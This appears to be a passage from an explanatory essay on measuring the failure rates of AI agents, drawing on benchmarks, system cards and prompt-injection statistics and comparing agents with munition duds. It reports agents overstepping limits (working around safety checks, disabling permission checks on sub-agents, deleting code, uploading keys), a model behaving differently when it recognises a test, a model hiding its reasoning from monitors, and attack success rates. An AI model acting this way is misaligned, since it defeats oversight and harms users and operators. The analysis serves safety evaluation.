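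The formula also applies to the steps within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time if it couldn't correct any mistakes. Agents can correct many mistakes, however, because they can detect that a step has failed and try again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions came in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

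If each try succeeds 96 to 98 percent of the time, four independent tries will all succeed 85 to 92 percent of the time, so the formula alone can account for most of the drop. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task and leave it unsupervised. The five models got at least one answer right in every group, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

These percentages overstate how often the models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors involved reading images. The exam also tests single answers without tools, so it measures the models inside agents rather than whole agents.

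In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 customer service tasks in which the agent could change bookings and issue refunds.

Their measure of consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all of its five tries scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

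Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions, but most coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random. Newer models also broke the rules of the task less often and estimated their own chances of success more accurately.

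This study can detect differences of several percentage points, but it cannot measure rates of one in a million. Even if an agent completed all 26 customer service tasks five times without breaking a rule, the upper confidence bound on its rate of rule-breaking would be about 2.3 percent. The answer key also has to be more reliable than the agent. The customer service test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, so an agent could do the right thing and still be marked as failing.

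### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts (the instructions or questions people give it) before releasing it to users who send billions. A test without failures puts an upper bound on the average failure rate but doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict failures in larger samples.

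They first estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the unwanted output. One way is to run the same prompt hundreds of times and count how often the output appears. Calculating the probability of a particular output directly from the model takes less compute. They then took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and looked at how quickly the probabilities rose towards the top of the list.

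If p is the failure probability of the worst prompt among n, their method assumes that for large n:

−ln(−ln p) = A + B × ln n

The researchers fit the constants A and B to the ten worst prompts. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is 0.75 in the invented example below. The first two rows come from the test and the others from the formula.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
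|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1 percent |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6 percent |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4 percent |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. Among a million prompts, however, one would probably fail about once in 20 tries. The equivalent for bomblets would be to measure how much force each fuze needed, instead of recording only whether the bomblet exploded.

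Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They based forecasts on 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on the average prompt. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

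Forecasts improved with larger tests. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem deserves attention, but too rough for enforcing a limit. In the example of ten serious errors a day, a factor of ten either way means anything from one to 100.

The researchers also asked models to choose between two actions in invented situations, to see whether they would, for example, seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does when it can use tools.

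The method also depends on prompts in use coming from the same distribution as prompts in the test. Norway's trial of the M85 relied on a similar assumption, because its crews fired every shell at hard gravel. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may find new purposes for a model and that attackers adapt to its answers. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 prompts, so applying the method to billions of prompts requires assuming that the straight line continues well beyond the range they checked.

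### What happens in real use

Unlike armies, software developers can have their agents record every action, so they know the denominator of the failure rate, which King and colleagues had to reconstruct from shell fragments in Lebanon. Finding the errors among those actions is harder than counting the actions.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. gu-log (2026), a blog, reproduced the company's early results. The full system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

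With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. It was probably higher than the rate for the invented cases, but the two sets contained different kinds of error, so the difference doesn't show how much harder real use is.

Anthropic could have missed fewer errors by accepting more false alarms. The first stage of the system, used alone, missed only 1.8 percent of the invented leaks, but it flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. A fleet that takes ten million actions a day would then produce 850,000 false alarms instead of 40,000, and people who get too many warnings stop reading them.

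*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how badly people review an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

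The detailed counts also help test whether a human would be a good backup for auto mode. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through. If human and machine errors were independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only 6. Some dangerous commands were apparently hard for both the testers and auto mode to detect. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate the combination's safety, as it did with the M85's two fuzes.

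Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model graded the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode included an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

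This is better evidence than a laboratory test, but it isn't a failure rate for the fleet because the percentage is of flagged sessions, not all sessions. A change in what the safety system flags could change the percentage without changing the amount of harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, gives a fleet-wide figure for another problem. Monitoring inside the company found that the model rarely worked around safety checks, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

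At ten million responses a day, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 1,000 cases a day. Most may do no damage, since a workaround is not itself a serious error. But the rate includes only cases that the monitoring caught, and it is based on use by Anthropic staff, who may give the model different work than outside customers do.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a bomblet, a language model may behave differently when someone is measuring it, because the test is part of the text it reads. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, describes how that model's behavior changes when it detects that someone is grading it.

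A model that can recognise tests could have a measured failure rate far below its true rate. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but behaves in the other 10 percent as it would in real use, its measured failure rate will be one-tenth of the true rate. Adding more tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Nobody has established how large the effect is for agents in general, and it could differ between kinds of error.

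Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem, since most of the model's inputs there are not tests. But according to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### People who look for the failure

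Mud makes bomblets fail, but AI agents face opponents who search for the agent most likely to fail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes prompt injection as an attack that instructs an agent to carry out an unauthorised task. The instruction can be hidden in a web page or document that the agent reads during its normal work.

Anthropic publishes success rates for such attacks in controlled tests. The table combines figures from the company's post on its browser defences with figures from its system cards, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Digital Applied.

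| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, with safeguards | 100 per test environment | 1.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41 percent |
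| Claude Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0 percent |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests differ, and some rates are per attempt while others are based on whether any of several attempts worked. The 1.4 percent for Opus 4.5 is per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wrote that a success rate of 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk".

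The figures for Opus 4.6 show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one in 200 would be practically certain to succeed, but 21.4 percent of attacks still failed after 200 attempts. Evidently, every attempt failed in some situations, while in others an attempt soon succeeded. Attackers benefit because they can abandon the difficult situations and concentrate on the easy ones.

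Newer models have done much better. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, though its competitor OpenAI had said that the problem might never be fully solved. With no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3 percent.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 hidden attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode, 5.83 percent succeeded. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its safeguards, so the difference between the companies' results may not last.

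If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound for the Claude models would be about 0.4 percent. If repeating an attack revealed nothing new, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4 percent. The correct bound is probably between the two.

Neither bound predicts how many agents a determined attacker could mislead, because that depends more on how many copies are exposed to one working attack than on the average over all attacks. Suppose one hostile text in 1,000 works. An attacker who finds it will stop using the others. If he puts it on a page that 50,000 copies of the same agent read, most of them could follow it, even though the measured success rate was 0.1 percent.

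### What risk do developers accept?

Developers mostly set relative standards. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests, much as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. This standard is easy to meet, because users approve 97 percent of these requests and the paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones. It is still a sensible standard for choosing between the two modes. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

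A relative standard doesn't limit total harm. Auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, and business customers who adopted it completed about 25 percent more code changes. If harm per session really fell from 6.3 to 2.4 percent, usage would have to grow to about 2.6 times its previous level to cancel the benefit. But this calculation can't show whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

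No major developer appears to have published a maximum rate of serious errors per action for its agents. Anthropic uses labels such as "low" for catastrophic risks. In September 2026 it raised its rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

 The system card's summary attaches no probability to either label, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

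In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the next version. Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then uses judgement to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but wants to know what biological test result would have triggered the next threshold. Without a figure stated in advance, a developer can keep deciding that each small increase is not quite enough to cross it.

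Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, so the fleet's ten million actions a day are about 28,000 hours of work. At the aviation rate, the fleet would have one catastrophic error in about 100 years, compared with ten serious errors a day at a rate of one per million actions.

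Most agents don't need to meet the aviation target, because few of their errors could kill hundreds of people. It would also be very hard to prove that they met it. Aircraft engineers can analyse parts and backups separately, but nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. A target that can't be tested might only create false confidence. For more common errors, though, developers have enough data to set a maximum rate and publish the results.

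Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an agent meet minimum scores for consistency and safety before a company lets it work on live systems, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting without that approval. The researchers leave the thresholds to the organisations using the agents.

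### How far does the comparison with bomblets hold?

The N × p calculation also applies to agents, as does the warning about simultaneous failures, because copies of one model share its faults. But the copies don't always fail together. Rabanser and colleagues got different results from repeated runs even after turning off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. A bad prompt may therefore cause every copy to fail, or only a few.

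Agent failures vary much more in severity than duds do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), another survey, describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. If 999 in 1,000 errors cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million, the average cost is about $1,010. But someone who examines 300 random errors has a 74 percent chance of finding only $10 errors and concluding that the average is $10.

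A single score can hide this difference. Rabanser and colleagues multiply an agent's chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of its violations, which are weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks therefore scores the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1 percent. They recognise the danger of averaging and keep safety out of their overall reliability score. But their weights still count a severe violation only four times as much as a minor one, which seems far too little for an agent that deletes a company's database.

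Errors by AI agents are clearly easier to stop or undo once they begin than failures of physical devices. In Norway, the M85's self-destruct mechanism worked in only a fifth of the cases where the main fuze failed. Auto mode caught 83 percent of the 52 real cases in its early test. At that rate, 1.7 of the ten serious errors a day in the earlier example would get through. If people could undo half of those, a share invented for illustration, about 310 a year would do lasting harm.

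Whether people can undo an agent's error depends on the action. They can restore a deleted file from a backup and perhaps get a payment refunded, but they can't take back leaked data once a stranger has seen it. Anthropic's internal log of agents that exceeded their instructions includes cases where agents deleted branches of code and uploaded an access key to an internal computing cluster. If somebody notices in time, a company can often recover the code, and it can cancel the key.

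Catching a bad update quickly matters because a developer can update every copy at once, as with driverless cars. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors from one to 100 per million actions, and the developer takes three hours to notice and reverse it. A fleet that takes ten million actions a day would make about 125 serious errors in that time. If the developer updated only 1 percent of the agents first, those agents would make about one. They would normally make one in ten days, so even one within three hours would be a reason to stop the update.

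A developer can log, update or stop only the copies of a model that it controls. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, other people can run copies on their own computers. The developer has no control over those copies, though whoever runs one can still switch it off.
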